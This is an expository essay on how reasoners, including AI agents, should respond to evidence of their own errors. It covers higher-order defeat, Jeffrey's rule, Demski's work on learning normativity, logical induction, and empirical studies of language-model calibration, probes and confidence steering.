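Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, argues that the problem begins earlier, with the prior. Bayesians usually assume that a rational agent has opinions about what any evidence would support before she sees it. If Aisha's readings support "enough fuel", then before take-off she should already have a high credence in "enough fuel" conditional on those readings. Before take-off, she also regards her later brain state as irrelevant to what the readings would show. So if she updates as she planned to, she will ignore the warning about hypoxia. Adding hypotheses about her future lapses to the model makes no difference, because under her prior they are irrelevant to whether she has enough fuel, given the readings.

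The agent that repairs bugs avoided this problem by updating on the fact that it had *reached* a certain conclusion, rather than on the test output itself. Schoenfield calls this approach instrumentalism, because it treats reasoning like a thermometer or any other instrument. If an agent has a prior credence *p* in a claim, and its reasoning is right with probability *r* whether or not the claim is true, then after concluding that the claim is true its credence should be

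*pr* ÷ [*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]

If *r* is 0.5, this equals *p*. So someone who learns that her reasoning was no better than chance should return to the credence she had before she reasoned. Aisha should return to 50% only if that was her starting credence. If she was 80% confident before she looked at the gauges, because the ground crew nearly always fills the tank, she should return to 80%. White's rule, which matches credence to reliability, would give her 50% in both cases, which is wrong in the second.

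This looks like a complete Bayesian account of higher-order defeat. But Schoenfield argues that it breaks down if what the "instrument" measures is what the evidence makes it rational to believe:

1. For the warning to leave Aisha undecided about whether the readings support "enough", she must have been undecided about this before she reasoned.
2. If she was undecided about what the readings support, her credence in "enough" given the readings alone should have been 0.5, since her beliefs about the fuel should fit her beliefs about what is rational.
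3. But if the rational credence given the readings alone is 0.5, the readings alone support neither answer.
4. Once Aisha realises this, she should be confident that the readings do *not* support "enough". She can't be undecided about it any more, and her reasoning can't lead her to judge that they do.

Aisha reasons to find out what is rational, and rationality is also the standard for how she should use the results of her reasoning. Schoenfield thinks the notion of rationality can't consistently fill both roles.

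She sketches a solution that distinguishes two kinds of credence. Reflective credence is what a person would think after careful reasoning, and instantaneous credence is what they would say within a few seconds. Before take-off, Aisha's reflective credence in "enough" given the readings is high, but her instantaneous credence is 0.5 because she hasn't thought about it yet. When she does the calculation, she finds out what her reflective credence is and defers to it as she would to an expert. When she learns about the hypoxia, she stops deferring to it and returns to 0.5. Her instantaneous credences follow Bayes' rule throughout.

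Her reflective credences don't, because no amount of thinking will make her confident while she is at that altitude. Schoenfield compares this with "paper-credences", the opinions a person would have after reading every piece of paper within arm's reach. If somebody moves a newspaper that forecasts rain out of reach, the person's paper-credence in rain changes even though she hasn't learned anything.

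The agent that repairs bugs avoids the contradiction in much the same way. It considers how often its conclusions are true, not what rationality requires. Unlike an ideal Bayesian agent, which would never need to work through anything, it has no settled conclusion about what a test output shows until it has worked through the output. So the conservative answer may be right for agents of this kind.

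### Changing one's mind without an observation

The laws of probability require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, including unproved ones. Suppose someone is 60% confident that 1,001 is a prime number. She divides it by 7, gets exactly 143, and drops to 0%. This is an obvious improvement, but Bayes' rule can't explain it. If her credences had obeyed the laws of probability, she would already have been certain that 7 × 143 = 1,001, and conditioning on it would have changed nothing.

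Real agents learn a great deal in this way, because they don't know all the consequences of what they believe. They can also discover flaws in their update rules this way. An agent might simply think about how it has used base rates and realise that it has given them too little weight.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that even observation doesn't always fit Bayes' rule, because people often can't say exactly what they have learned. In his example, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. Suppose that afterwards his credence that it is green goes up from 0.3 to 0.7. He hasn't become certain of anything about the cloth, and he couldn't describe how it looked precisely enough to condition on the description. If he is a shopkeeper who thinks that green cloth has a 40% chance of selling tomorrow and other cloth has an 80% chance, Jeffrey's rule gives his new credence in a sale:

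P(sale given green) × new P(green) + P(sale given not green) × new P(not green)

= 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.52

Before he looked at the cloth, it was 0.68. Bayes' rule is the special case of Jeffrey's rule in which the new credence in green is 1. Jeffrey's rule shows how a change in one credence should affect others, but not how large the first change should be.

Jeffrey's rule can handle vague information about one's own reasoning. Suppose a colleague of the bug-repairing agent complains about its recent work without mentioning a particular mistake. Starting from its original credences, the agent might lower its credence in the 90% hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.3. It should then be 69% confident in its next conclusion. But the rule assumes that some conditional credences stay the same, such as the 40% chance of a sale if the cloth is green. When an agent changes its update rule in a way its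 model doesn't include, the conditional credences change.

Jeffrey's broader view, which he called radical probabilism, allows for this. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, defends it in his 2020 essay *Radical Probabilism*. On this view, rational people can change their credences without applying a fixed rule to an observation. Their credences should still be coherent at any time, and people who trust their future reasoning shouldn't expect their credences to rise or fall on average. The agent in our first example satisfies this condition because it expects to go up to 78% with probability 0.75 and down to 66% with probability 0.25, which average out to its present 75%.

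If the agent instead expected to be at 70% tomorrow on average, it should move to 70% today. Otherwise it might pay 75 cents for a bet it expects to sell for 70. So if an agent can tell that it will correct its update rule in a certain direction, it should make the correction now. The condition doesn't apply if the agent expects to change its mind for bad reasons. Someone who knows a drug will make her overconfident tomorrow shouldn't become overconfident today.

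A conservative Bayesian can reply that we can often redescribe such changes as conditioning. We could add "the cloth gave me this particular impression" to the shopkeeper's model, with probabilities chosen so that conditioning on it takes him from 0.3 to 0.7. With a finite number of possibilities, this works for any change that doesn't raise a credence from zero. The redescription shows that the change is mathematically compatible with Bayes' rule, but not that the shopkeeper had a prior for that impression or could have used one to work out what to think. It also fails when an agent thinks of a kind of error that its model did not include, which may be when it most needs to change its rule.

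### Feedback on the whole process

If an agent can't list all its possible errors in advance, people will have to point some of them out. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021), Demski asks what it would take for an AI system to learn from such corrections when nothing it starts with is completely reliable. "Normativity" here means correctness, or what one ought to do. His main example is language. Children learn correct grammar from adults who make mistakes, and nobody can fully state its rules.

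Engineers usually train a machine learning system with a loss function, a formula that measures how bad its outputs are. Writing a formula that captures exactly what people want is hard. Engineers can instead let the system learn what people want from their feedback, but then it needs a method for interpreting the feedback, and that method could be wrong too. Demski suggests the system should be able to learn at every level, including how to learn and how to learn how to learn.

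This would not work if the system needed separate feedback for each level, since people can only comment on a few. Demski therefore wants the levels to share what they learn. If a reviewer points out that an agent trusts a library because its authors are famous, the agent should also become suspicious of its habit of trusting feedback from famous people. The model with several programming languages shared information similarly, but only between tasks at the same level.

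Feedback can also be wrong. A reviewer should be able to say that she is only 70% sure that an answer is bad, and the system should be able to revise its interpretation of her past feedback. If it discovers, for example, that she has been rejecting every report longer than two pages, it should go back over all her rejections and stop treating those of long reports as evidence of faulty analysis.

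Demski also wants people to be able to criticise both reasoning and results. An agent that declares a library safe because its authors are famous may be right, so checking the answer wouldn't reveal the faulty reasoning. A reviewer could instead tell the agent not to infer safety from fame.

Deleting the hypothesis that the reviewer criticised doesn't teach a Bayesian agent to avoid similar ones. Suppose the agent has three hypotheses about which libraries are safe. Two rely on the authors' fame and have credences of 0.3 and 0.2, and the third relies on the code and has a credence of 0.5. If the reviewer rules out the first, the agent has to rescale the others so that they add up to 1. The second then rises from 0.2 to about 0.29, even though the reviewer's criticism applies to it just as much.

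One solution is to add a second level of hypotheses about which first-level hypotheses are badly reasoned. The agent could then learn that relying on fame is a mistake in general. Demski objects that the second-level hypotheses could be just as faulty, and this design gives people no way to criticise them. A third level would have the same problem. He wants people to be able to give feedback on the whole process, with no separate overseer that is exempt from criticism.

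In the resulting system, hypotheses would have implications for how much to trust each other and themselves, which seems to conflict with Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent has equal credence in three hypotheses, A, B and C. It observes something with a probability of 0.8 under A and C and 0.2 under B. By Bayes' rule, A and C should each rise to 0.44 and B should fall to 0.11. But suppose A also implies that C is badly reasoned. The agent is now more confident in A, so it has more reason to distrust C, and C should end up below A. Under Bayes' rule they should remain equal, because both gave the observation the same probability.

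It gets more complicated if C also criticises B, and B defends A. Each change then leads to others, and the agent's confidence in a hypothesis may depend on its confidence in that same hypothesis. In a comment on the essay, Demski calls it "quite unclear" how this should work.

One reader suggested a simpler design: a system keeps a log of its thoughts, and a component reads the log and modifies the system, occasionally including the component itself. The reader saw a risk that the system would remove its own ability to improve further, but didn't think this problem was insurmountable. Demski agreed that solving it needn't take years. He thinks meeting all his requirements together is harder, because a solution to one may rule out a solution to another.

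An early design of Demski's shows how this can happen. The system repeatedly uses its reasoning procedures to choose better ones until further rounds make no difference, which removes the need for a highest level. But a bad procedure at the start could choose successors that look harmless but contain subtle flaws. The original procedure would no longer be in the final system, so criticising it would no longer help.

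Demski returned to these questions in later essays, collected in the sequence *Pointing at Normativity*. One of them, *Complete Feedback*, contrasts systems that accept feedback on only some of their beliefs, such as predictions of what they will observe, with systems that accept feedback on everything. Accepting feedback on everything may not help much in practice, since people often struggle to judge abstract rules about reasoning without a concrete case. But if people could criticise every part of a system, at least no error would be uncorrectable by design.

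### Who corrects the corrector

Philosophers face a similar problem when they try to say which rules rational people follow. If evidence can count against any rule, it can count against the rule for responding to such evidence. Lasonen-Aarnio considers and rejects three ways to deal with this.

The first is to build exceptions into the rules. Take the rule that people should believe what they seem to see, unless they have reason to think appearances are misleading. Someone who believes it is snowing may learn that she has taken a drug that makes people misjudge how things *seem* to them. This isn't evidence that appearances are misleading, so the rule still supports her belief. Adding an exception for evidence that she has misapplied the rule only starts a regress, because she could also get evidence that she has misapplied the amended rule.

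The second is to rank the rules, so that a rule about evidence of hypoxia overrides a rule about fuel gauges. Her objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is that the higher rules must be open to doubt too, so there would have to be infinitely many levels. People would also need a rule for deciding which level applies to them, and they could get evidence against that rule too.

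The third is a single "Über-rule" that specifies the rational response to every possible situation. It would never conflict with another rule, but Lasonen-Aarnio thinks it would be too complicated for anyone to grasp and unlike the rules people follow. It would also have to be immune to defeat, and she asks why, if we accept that, we shouldn't say the same about the simple rule that Aisha should believe what her readings support. This is part of her case for level-splitting.

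Bradley (2019) defends the Über-rule in *Are There Indefeasible Epistemic Rules?* He starts with Lewis's Principal Principle, which already has an exception for people with direct information about the outcome, and adds another for evidence against the principle itself. If an apparently reliable person says that credences shouldn't match objective probabilities, one should become less confident in the principle, and one's credences may then differ a little from the probabilities. The amended principle needs another exception for evidence against it, and so on. Bradley accepts that the complete rule may be infinitely long.

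Bradley answers Lasonen-Aarnio's question by distinguishing a rule that applies to everyone from a rule that no one can rationally doubt. He thinks the Über-rule applies to everyone, but that people can still get misleading evidence against it and rationally lose confidence in it.

Another way to avoid conflicts is to treat each piece of evidence as only *a* reason to believe something, which other reasons can outweigh. Bradley rejects this because other information can reverse what a piece of evidence supports. If someone knows that she has taken a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red, a table's red appearance is a reason to believe that it is blue, not a weak reason to believe that it is red. *Defeasibility in Epistemology* uses formal logic to show that rules with exceptions and rules that supply reasons are in a clear sense equivalent, so the choice between them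 may matter less than it seems.

In *Anti-Exceptionalism About Requirements of Epistemic Rationality*, Field (2020) objects to Bradley's claim that what rationality requires depends heavily on the situation. Bradley thinks a simple rule stops applying to people who have enough evidence against it, so breaking it is no longer a mistake for them. Field thinks that evidence about rationality, like any other evidence, can lead people to rational but false beliefs.

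An infinitely long rule is also useless as a procedure. Bradley admits that a finite rule would guide people's thinking better, but his theory is about what makes beliefs rational. An actual agent has to stop checking at some point. Schoenfield points out that not every inference is open to higher-order defeat, so an agent can treat its complicated reasoning as an instrument without needing a second one to read it.

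How much an agent loses by stopping depends on how bad the remaining errors are. The bug-repairing agent's confidence in its next conclusion fell from 75% to 66% after its record showed one failure. If it then learns that the record mislabels 2% of results at random, its confidence should rise only to about 67%. If the record mislabels half the results, it is worthless, and the agent should go back to 75%. So it makes sense to check the record, and perhaps whatever the agent uses to check it, but a minor fault several levels up will usually make little difference.

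### Rules that can undermine themselves

The principle that evidence of faulty reasoning should lower one's confidence faces a special difficulty when it is applied to itself. Suppose Sam accepts this principle, and then many philosophers he respects tell him it is wrong. This is evidence that he reasoned badly when he accepted it, so by his own principle he should become less confident in it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two problems that follow. The first arises if Sam also has evidence that he made a mistake about something else, such as a restaurant bill. The principle requires him to be less confident about the bill, but it also seems to require him to be less willing to follow the principle, and so to stay more confident about the bill. The second problem is that Sam could get stuck in a loop. Once he gives up the principle, he no longer has a reason to respond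 to the philosophers' criticism, so he should return to the principle. Then their criticism counts against the principle again.

Elga, who had defended a version of the principle for disagreements, responded to this problem by arguing that the principle doesn't apply to itself. As Bradley presents the argument, Elga imagines that the magazine *Consumer Reports* reviews consumer magazines and always ranks itself first. An editor could answer a charge of bias by saying that the magazine can't consistently recommend certain toasters while also claiming that another magazine gives better advice about toasters. Elga thinks the most basic rules for forming beliefs are similar, because nobody can consistently follow such a rule while accepting that a conflicting rule is better. Titelbaum extends the exemption to every truth about what rationality requires.

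Bradley replies that if the editor knows a rival magazine has a larger budget and tests more toasters, she should advise readers to trust the rival. Even if some basic rules have to recommend themselves, Elga would need to show that the principle about disagreement is one of them. Christensen finds it hard to believe that a philosopher who is only moderately reliable could be especially immune to error about this one principle, when many people he respects reject it.

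Bradley's solution is for Sam to move straight to a stable position in which he takes the criticism seriously and has less confidence in the principle. He doesn't have to discard the criticism just because he used the principle to respond to it. Other philosophers avoid the problem by denying that people's attitude to such principles is belief.

Christensen argues that Sam never has to enter the loop, which begins only if Sam must stop following the principle once he doubts it. The principle only requires people to lower their confidence when they have evidence of faulty reasoning, not to follow whichever rules they currently think are best. It could also be correct even for people who have good reason to doubt it. So Sam should become less confident in the principle but continue to follow it. Elga thinks Sam should follow it and also remain confident that he ought to.

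The drawback of Christensen's answer is that it makes Sam akratic. But Christensen already accepts that some akratic beliefs are rational, and this seems to be one of the better candidates. Suppose Sam tries to avoid akrasia by taking an average. He is now 40% confident in the principle, which would lower his confidence in his answer to the restaurant bill to 50%. He is 60% confident in the steadfast view, which would keep it at 90%. The weighted average is 74%. But averaging is a rule too, and Sam could get evidence against it. Whatever he does next, he will be following some rule that he hasn't first shown to be correct.

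## A reasoner whose predictable errors get corrected

Sam can ask whether anybody could predict the mistakes his rule leads him to make, even though he cannot first prove that the rule is correct. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) turns this idea into a precise standard for reasoning about mathematics and describes an algorithm that meets it. Roughly, a reasoner meets the standard if no efficient procedure can profit forever by betting against its credences. A predictable error would allow such profit, so errors of this kind must shrink toward zero, without a separate overseer to look for them.

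The standard applies to reasoners who have not yet worked out everything that follows from what they know, like the person unsure whether 1,001 is prime. They need credences in the meantime, and some ways of choosing them are better than others.

### Prices, traders and the criterion

The reasoner assigns credences to sentences in a formal language that can describe numbers or the behaviour of computer programs. One such sentence might be "This function runs a forbidden command when given this input". Meanwhile, a slow, reliable process proves theorems. By day *n*, it might have found every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner's task is to have sensible credences long before the process finds proofs.

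Garrabrant and colleagues treat each credence as a price. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and a reasoner with a credence of 0.60 will buy or sell shares at 60 cents. In *Stuff That's Happened*, Aaronson calls the result a marketplace for "mathematical truth futures".

The traders are computer programs. Each day, a trader reads all the prices so far and decides which shares to buy and sell. It must be efficient, meaning the time it takes to choose its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

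A trader *exploits* the reasoner if its possible losses are capped at a fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50, and a trader buys one share a day. Until a proof appears, the trader might lose everything it has spent. Once a proof appears, every share is worth $1 and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. The cap matters because a gambler who doubles his stake after every loss can also expect to come out ahead eventually, but only by risking more and more.

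The logical induction criterion says that no efficient trader exploits the reasoner. A reasoner that meets it is a logical inductor.

The criterion relaxes a demand from an older argument for the laws of probability, that a rational person should never accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. This demand is too strong for mathematics, because a bookmaker could win just by knowing a theorem that the other person hasn't proved yet. Garrabrant and colleagues require protection only against unlimited losses to bookmakers with limited computing time.

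### A correction worked through

Suppose that each day the reasoner considers a new sentence of a recognisable kind, such as a claim that a certain sort of program will output an even number. It always sets the price at 0.60, but only 30% of these sentences are true.

A trader that notices this can sell a share in each sentence. For every 100 shares, it receives $60 and later pays out $30, so it gains 30 cents per share on average. To limit its risk, it can wait for a proof or disproof of one sentence before selling a share in another. If 30% of the sentences it picks are true in the long run, it can lose only a limited amount in an unlucky streak, and its profits keep growing.

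The criterion rules this out, so the price cannot stay at 0.60. It can't keep returning there either, because the trader would profit each time. At a price of 0.20, a trader could also profit, by buying shares and gaining 10 cents on each, so the price has to approach 0.30.

This assumes that no efficient procedure can pick out a group of these sentences that is true more often or less often than the rest. Suppose the programs come in two equally common kinds, and the sentences are true 50% of the time for one and 10% for the other. A price of 0.30 for all of them would be right on average, but a trader could buy shares in the first kind and sell shares in the second, gaining an average of 20 cents per share. The prices must therefore approach 0.50 and 0.10. An agent that corrects itself with a single calibration curve can miss errors like these, as it did with chemistry and history.

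Traders can also profit from inconsistencies without knowing anything about the subject. The detective who corrected his credences in three suspects separately ended up with 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, although he knew that exactly one of them was guilty. A trader could buy one share in each suspect's guilt for a total of 90 cents and be sure of receiving $1. For mathematical claims of this form, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the sum of a logical inductor's prices approaches 1, even while it has not determined which claim is true.

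The agent that neglected base rates could correct itself only if base-rate neglect was on its list of possible errors. The criterion covers every efficient trader, including those that exploit errors nobody has thought of. It also covers errors in the corrections. If one trader's bets push a price too far, another can profit by pushing it back, so no trader's correction is final.

However, the traders can't challenge the process that proves theorems, because its results settle their bets. If it started from a false axiom, the prices would come to reflect that axiom. The chain of checks ends with this process, which seems reasonable for arithmetic but would be harder to accept if a human reviewer with her own biases settled the bets.

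### What the theorems guarantee

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many results from this one criterion. Most concern the price, on day *n*, of the *n*th sentence in a series that an efficient program can write out.

The calibration result also requires that every sentence in the series can be proved or disproved. If the reasoner assigns a probability of about 0.80 to infinitely many of these sentences, and the fraction of those that are true approaches a limit, that limit is about 0.80.

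The fraction of true sentences may never settle. Suppose a list starts with one sentence, followed by groups of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each group are all true if the group's own very remote digit of π is even, and all false otherwise. A reasoner that can't predict these digits should give every sentence a probability of 0.50. But the latest group always makes up about 90% of the list, so the fraction of true sentences swings between more than 90% and less than 10%. The theorem then guarantees only that the fraction keeps coming back to the reasoner's probability. A reasoner can therefore have a terrible record even when it is doing as well as it can.

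Calibration is also easy to fake. An agent whose 0.80 claims are true less than 80% of the time could raise that rate by giving 0.80 to a few claims it is sure of. The unbiasedness result is stronger because it applies to any selection of sentences that an efficient procedure can make from the sentences and the price history. Across the selection, the average price must match the fraction of sentences that are true, again provided that the difference between them converges.

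Timely feedback makes this last condition unnecessary. If an efficient procedure can determine whether each selected sentence is true before the next one comes up, the average error goes to zero even when the fraction of true sentences keeps fluctuating. This applies to an agent that sees a test result after every claim, but not to one that makes a thousand related claims before seeing any results.

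A logical inductor also comes to know its own credences. If its credence in a sentence today is 0.65, it will be nearly certain that this credence is between 0.60 and 0.70. This result requires a language that can describe the inductor's own computations. The inductor can still make errors when a credence is very close to one of the limits, but the margin in which this can happen shrinks over time.

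Self-knowledge can lead to paradoxes, such as the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 0.50". If the price is 0.40, the sentence is true and traders should buy. If it is 0.60, the sentence is false and they should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price approaches 0.50 so closely that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side of 0.50 it will fall on. This result resembles Egan and Elga's advice to suspend judgment when whatever one believes will be false. But if the threshold in the sentence is 0.80, the price approaches 0.80, so the stable credence isn't always 0.50.

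Finally, a logical inductor trusts its future credences. Its credence in a claim today is approximately what it expects that credence to be on a later day, which is the condition that radical probabilists place on people who trust their future reasoning. Conditional on its future credence in a claim being above 0.95, its present credence is at least about 0.95, even if it now thinks the claim is unlikely. The later day must be one that it can calculate efficiently, and the threshold has to be slightly blurred because of the paradoxical sentences. If its future credence in "my future credence in this sentence will be below 0.50" is exactly 0.50, the sentence is false, and the reasoner shouldn't defer to its future self about it.

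This trust doesn't extend to Aisha's case, because logical induction deals only with the systematic errors of a reasoner that is working properly. The theorem is about the prices the algorithm will compute when it runs correctly. Aisha worries that hypoxia has stopped her from running her usual procedure correctly, and a proof about the procedure can't rule that out.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

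It isn't obvious that any reasoner could meet the criterion, since there are infinitely many efficient traders and they can respond to whatever prices it sets. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It goes through a list that contains every efficient trader. On day *n*, only the first *n* traders take part, but each gets its turn eventually.
2. It gives each trader a budget and scales down any trade that could lose more than the budget allows. Since nobody knows how large a budget a good strategy needs, it runs copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on.
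3. It combines all these copies into a single "trading firm", giving less weight to later traders and larger budgets. The *k*th trader's copy with a budget of *b* dollars has a weight of 1/2^(*k*+*b*).
4. It sets prices at which the firm can gain at most 1/2^*n* dollars from its trades on day *n*, however the sentences turn out.

The firm's total gain never reaches $1, because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on stays below 1. If some efficient trader could exploit the prices, the firm would make unlimited profits too, since it holds a fixed share of that trader's bets and its other bets can lose at most $2 in total. So no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

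In step 4, the trades depend on the prices and the prices depend on the trades. Garrabrant and colleagues resolve this circularity by requiring each trader's orders to change gradually as prices change. A trader that bought everything below $0.50 and sold everything from $0.50 upwards might leave no price at which buying and selling balance. With gradual orders, there is a price in between at which the firm neither buys nor sells. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist for all the sentences at once, except that the firm may still place orders to buy at $1 or sell at $0, which can't earn it anything. The algorithm then tries sets of prices until it finds one that is close enough.

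In a simplified case, two traders trade shares in one kind of sentence, which is true 30% of the time. At a price of *p*, the first wants to buy 4 × (0.3 − *p*) shares, and the second wants to buy 0.6 − *p*. A negative number means selling. The orders balance at 0.36, where the first trader sells 0.24 shares to the second. The first gains 6 cents per share on average, and the second loses as much. As the second trader's budget runs down, the algorithm scales back its orders, and the price moves towards 0.30.

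### What a real agent would get

The criterion constrains a reasoner only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that one could completely ruin a logical inductor's credences on the 23rd day and it would still be a logical inductor. The same is true of any finite number of days, so a reasoner could have absurd credences for its first million days and still meet the criterion.

The algorithm does better than the criterion requires. Since the firm's gains stay below $1 and its other bets lose at most $2, the *k*th trader's copy with a budget of *b* dollars can gain at most 3 × 2^(*k*+*b*) dollars. If the trader that sells overpriced shares is tenth on the list and needs a budget of $5, it can gain at most $98,304, or about 330,000 sales at 30 cents per share. If it is hundredth on the list with the same budget, the limit is more than 10^32 dollars.

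These are upper limits, and the error might disappear much sooner. But they limit the number of profitable bets rather than the time the error lasts, and a trader that waits for proofs may bet very rarely. No program can calculate in general how long the error will last. If a program could calculate, for any theorem and any level below 1, such as 0.99, a day after which the theorem's price would stay above that level, it could also determine whether any given sentence was provable, which is impossible.

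The limits also show that the order of the list matters a great deal, but the criterion does not specify it. A trader that exploits a dangerous error could come very late in the list, long after traders that exploit trivial ones. The designer of a real agent could put the most important checks first, but would have to decide which those are.

Errors can persist when no outcome exposes them. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes a trader that starts with most of the wealth and uses it to make conditional bets, which count only if their condition is met. Suppose an agent can use one of two tools and chooses whichever it expects to work better. The rich trader bets heavily that the second tool would fail if the agent used it. The agent believes this and always uses the first tool. Because the condition is never met, the trader loses no money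 and can make the same bet again the next day. The second tool might be far better, but the agent would have to try it to find out.

Some mathematical sentences can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms in use. The calibration and unbiasedness results don't cover these, although traders can still exploit inconsistencies among them. For example, a program may run forever even though the axioms can't prove that it does. A logical inductor never becomes certain that such a program won't stop. It does become confident that the program won't stop within any number of steps it can calculate, so the remaining error concerns a question that no finite test could answer.

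Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use", and describe their running time as abysmal. In their proof, the search for prices tests each candidate set of prices against every combination of truth values for the sentences in that day's trades. With only 30 sentences, each candidate set requires more than a billion tests. The algorithm also has no way to select which questions to work on, whereas an agent reviewing code has to choose what to check.

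Inconsistent credences at any finite stage are a weaker objection to such a reasoner, because any reasoner that runs on a computer seems bound to have some left to correct, whatever method it uses. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that if credences give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and obey some standard laws of probability, no formula of arithmetic can define them, so no program can compute them. The most natural weaker requirement, based on what is provable, makes the credences definable but still not computable.

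*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians published a decade after the original paper, still presents logical induction as one answer to how an agent should assign probabilities to statements it hasn't proved or disproved. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped it would lead to practical methods, like those statisticians already use to combine the predictions of many models and give more weight to the ones that do well. A real agent could test its stated credences with a few dozen checks that need little compute, and let the successful checks adjust its next answers. This would protect it only against the errors those checks can find, so somebody would again have to think of the errors in advance.

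## How well language models know when they are wrong

A language model may already carry some information about which of its answers are wrong, even if nobody has designed a check for that kind of error. Agolli distinguishes three roles for this information. A model *contains* the information if someone could recover it from the model's internal states, and *uses* it if the information affects which conclusions the model reaches and keeps. The information is *available to self-assessment* if it affects what the model judges about its own conclusions.

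Information about a model's errors might show up in its internal activations, its reported confidence, or its decisions about whether to answer, and an experiment that finds it in one of these places doesn't show that it is present in the others. For example, if a model answers that the capital of Connecticut is Boston, its activations might differ in a recognisable way from those behind its correct answers, even though it reports that it is 95% sure. Another model might decline to answer but still report high confidence in its best guess.

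### Early results

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models of four sizes, up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models assigned well-calibrated probabilities to the lettered options in multiple-choice questions. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt, but got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

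"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" describes a two-step procedure for questions without multiple-choice options. The model first answered a question, for example about trivia, arithmetic or programming. It then saw its own answer and had to say whether the answer was true or false. The probability it gave to "true" is called P(True). The 52-billion-parameter model tended to give its correct answers a higher P(True) than its wrong ones, although models generally rated their own answers as too plausible. Models judged their answers more accurately if they first saw several of their other attempts at the question.

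Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. A model trained on trivia partly predicted which maths and coding questions it would get right, but its probabilities for these were poorly calibrated. Its predicted probability of answering correctly rose, as it should, when the prompt included a document containing the answer.

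A model could predict fairly well whether it will answer a question correctly just by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of about equal ability that had learned from different text. Each model predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, but the effect was small, so most of the apparent self-knowledge may have been knowledge about the questions.

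### What the internal states contain

As a model processes a token, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, known as a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model's answer is right. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using ten sets of questions.

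They measured success with the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike the Brier score, the AUC does not measure calibration.

The location of the activations turned out to matter. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the signal was strongest at "Hartford", while earlier studies had mostly looked at the end of the prompt or the end of the reply. These are the AUCs for a model called Mistral-7b-instruct, with each method focused on the exact answer:

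| Method | Trivia | Working out whom a pronoun refers to | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Using the lowest score the model gave to any token in the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe on the activations | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

On the pronoun questions, asking the model was worse than guessing, even though its activations separated right answers from wrong ones very well.

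The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because the researchers trained it on answers they had already marked right or wrong and gave the model no such training before asking for its judgement. The gap therefore shows that an outsider with marked answers can extract more information than the model reports, but it does not show that the model could have reported that information.

The probes also transferred poorly. A probe trained on one set of questions and tested on another rarely did better than the token scores, which require no training. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tests that required similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truth rather than a universal one. Using a probe on an agent that reviews code would therefore require many marked code reviews to train it.

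In another experiment, the models answered each question 30 times and the probe picked the answer it rated most likely to be right. This made little difference on questions a model usually got right. But when a model usually gave the same wrong answer and only occasionally the right one, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. The model's activations therefore helped to identify right answers that the model rarely gave.

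A probe can also predict what kind of error a model tends to make on a question. For Mistral-7b-instruct, the probe's AUC was 0.84 for identifying questions that produced more than ten different answers, but only 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Repeating a question is also least likely to expose these consistent errors.

### Whether models act on their confidence

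In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's confidence affects its decision to answer. They gave GPT-4o and three other models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability each model gave to its choice, rescaled using a different set of questions to improve calibration. They then asked the same questions again with a fifth option to decline to answer.

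GPT-4o now declined to answer 56.6% of the questions. The less confident it had been the first time, the more likely it was to decline, and its confidence predicted whether it would decline about ten times as strongly as the difficulty of the question did. It was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence had been about 77%.

To find out whether confidence was the cause, they intervened on the activations of Gemma 3 27B, a model whose internals are public:

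1. They collected 25 questions that the model had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 that it had answered correctly with low confidence.
2. They averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the network's activations that runs from low to high confidence.
3. While the model answered 500 other questions, they pushed its activations along this direction.

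Gemma declined 28.2% of questions without any intervention. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

This is good evidence that the model uses the information represented by that direction, but the information may not be purely about confidence. The researchers chose the 50 questions by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with the probability it gave to not answering, so the direction may partly represent a tendency to decline. A statistical analysis attributes about 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule for declining, but its measure of confidence also includes the probability of not answering.

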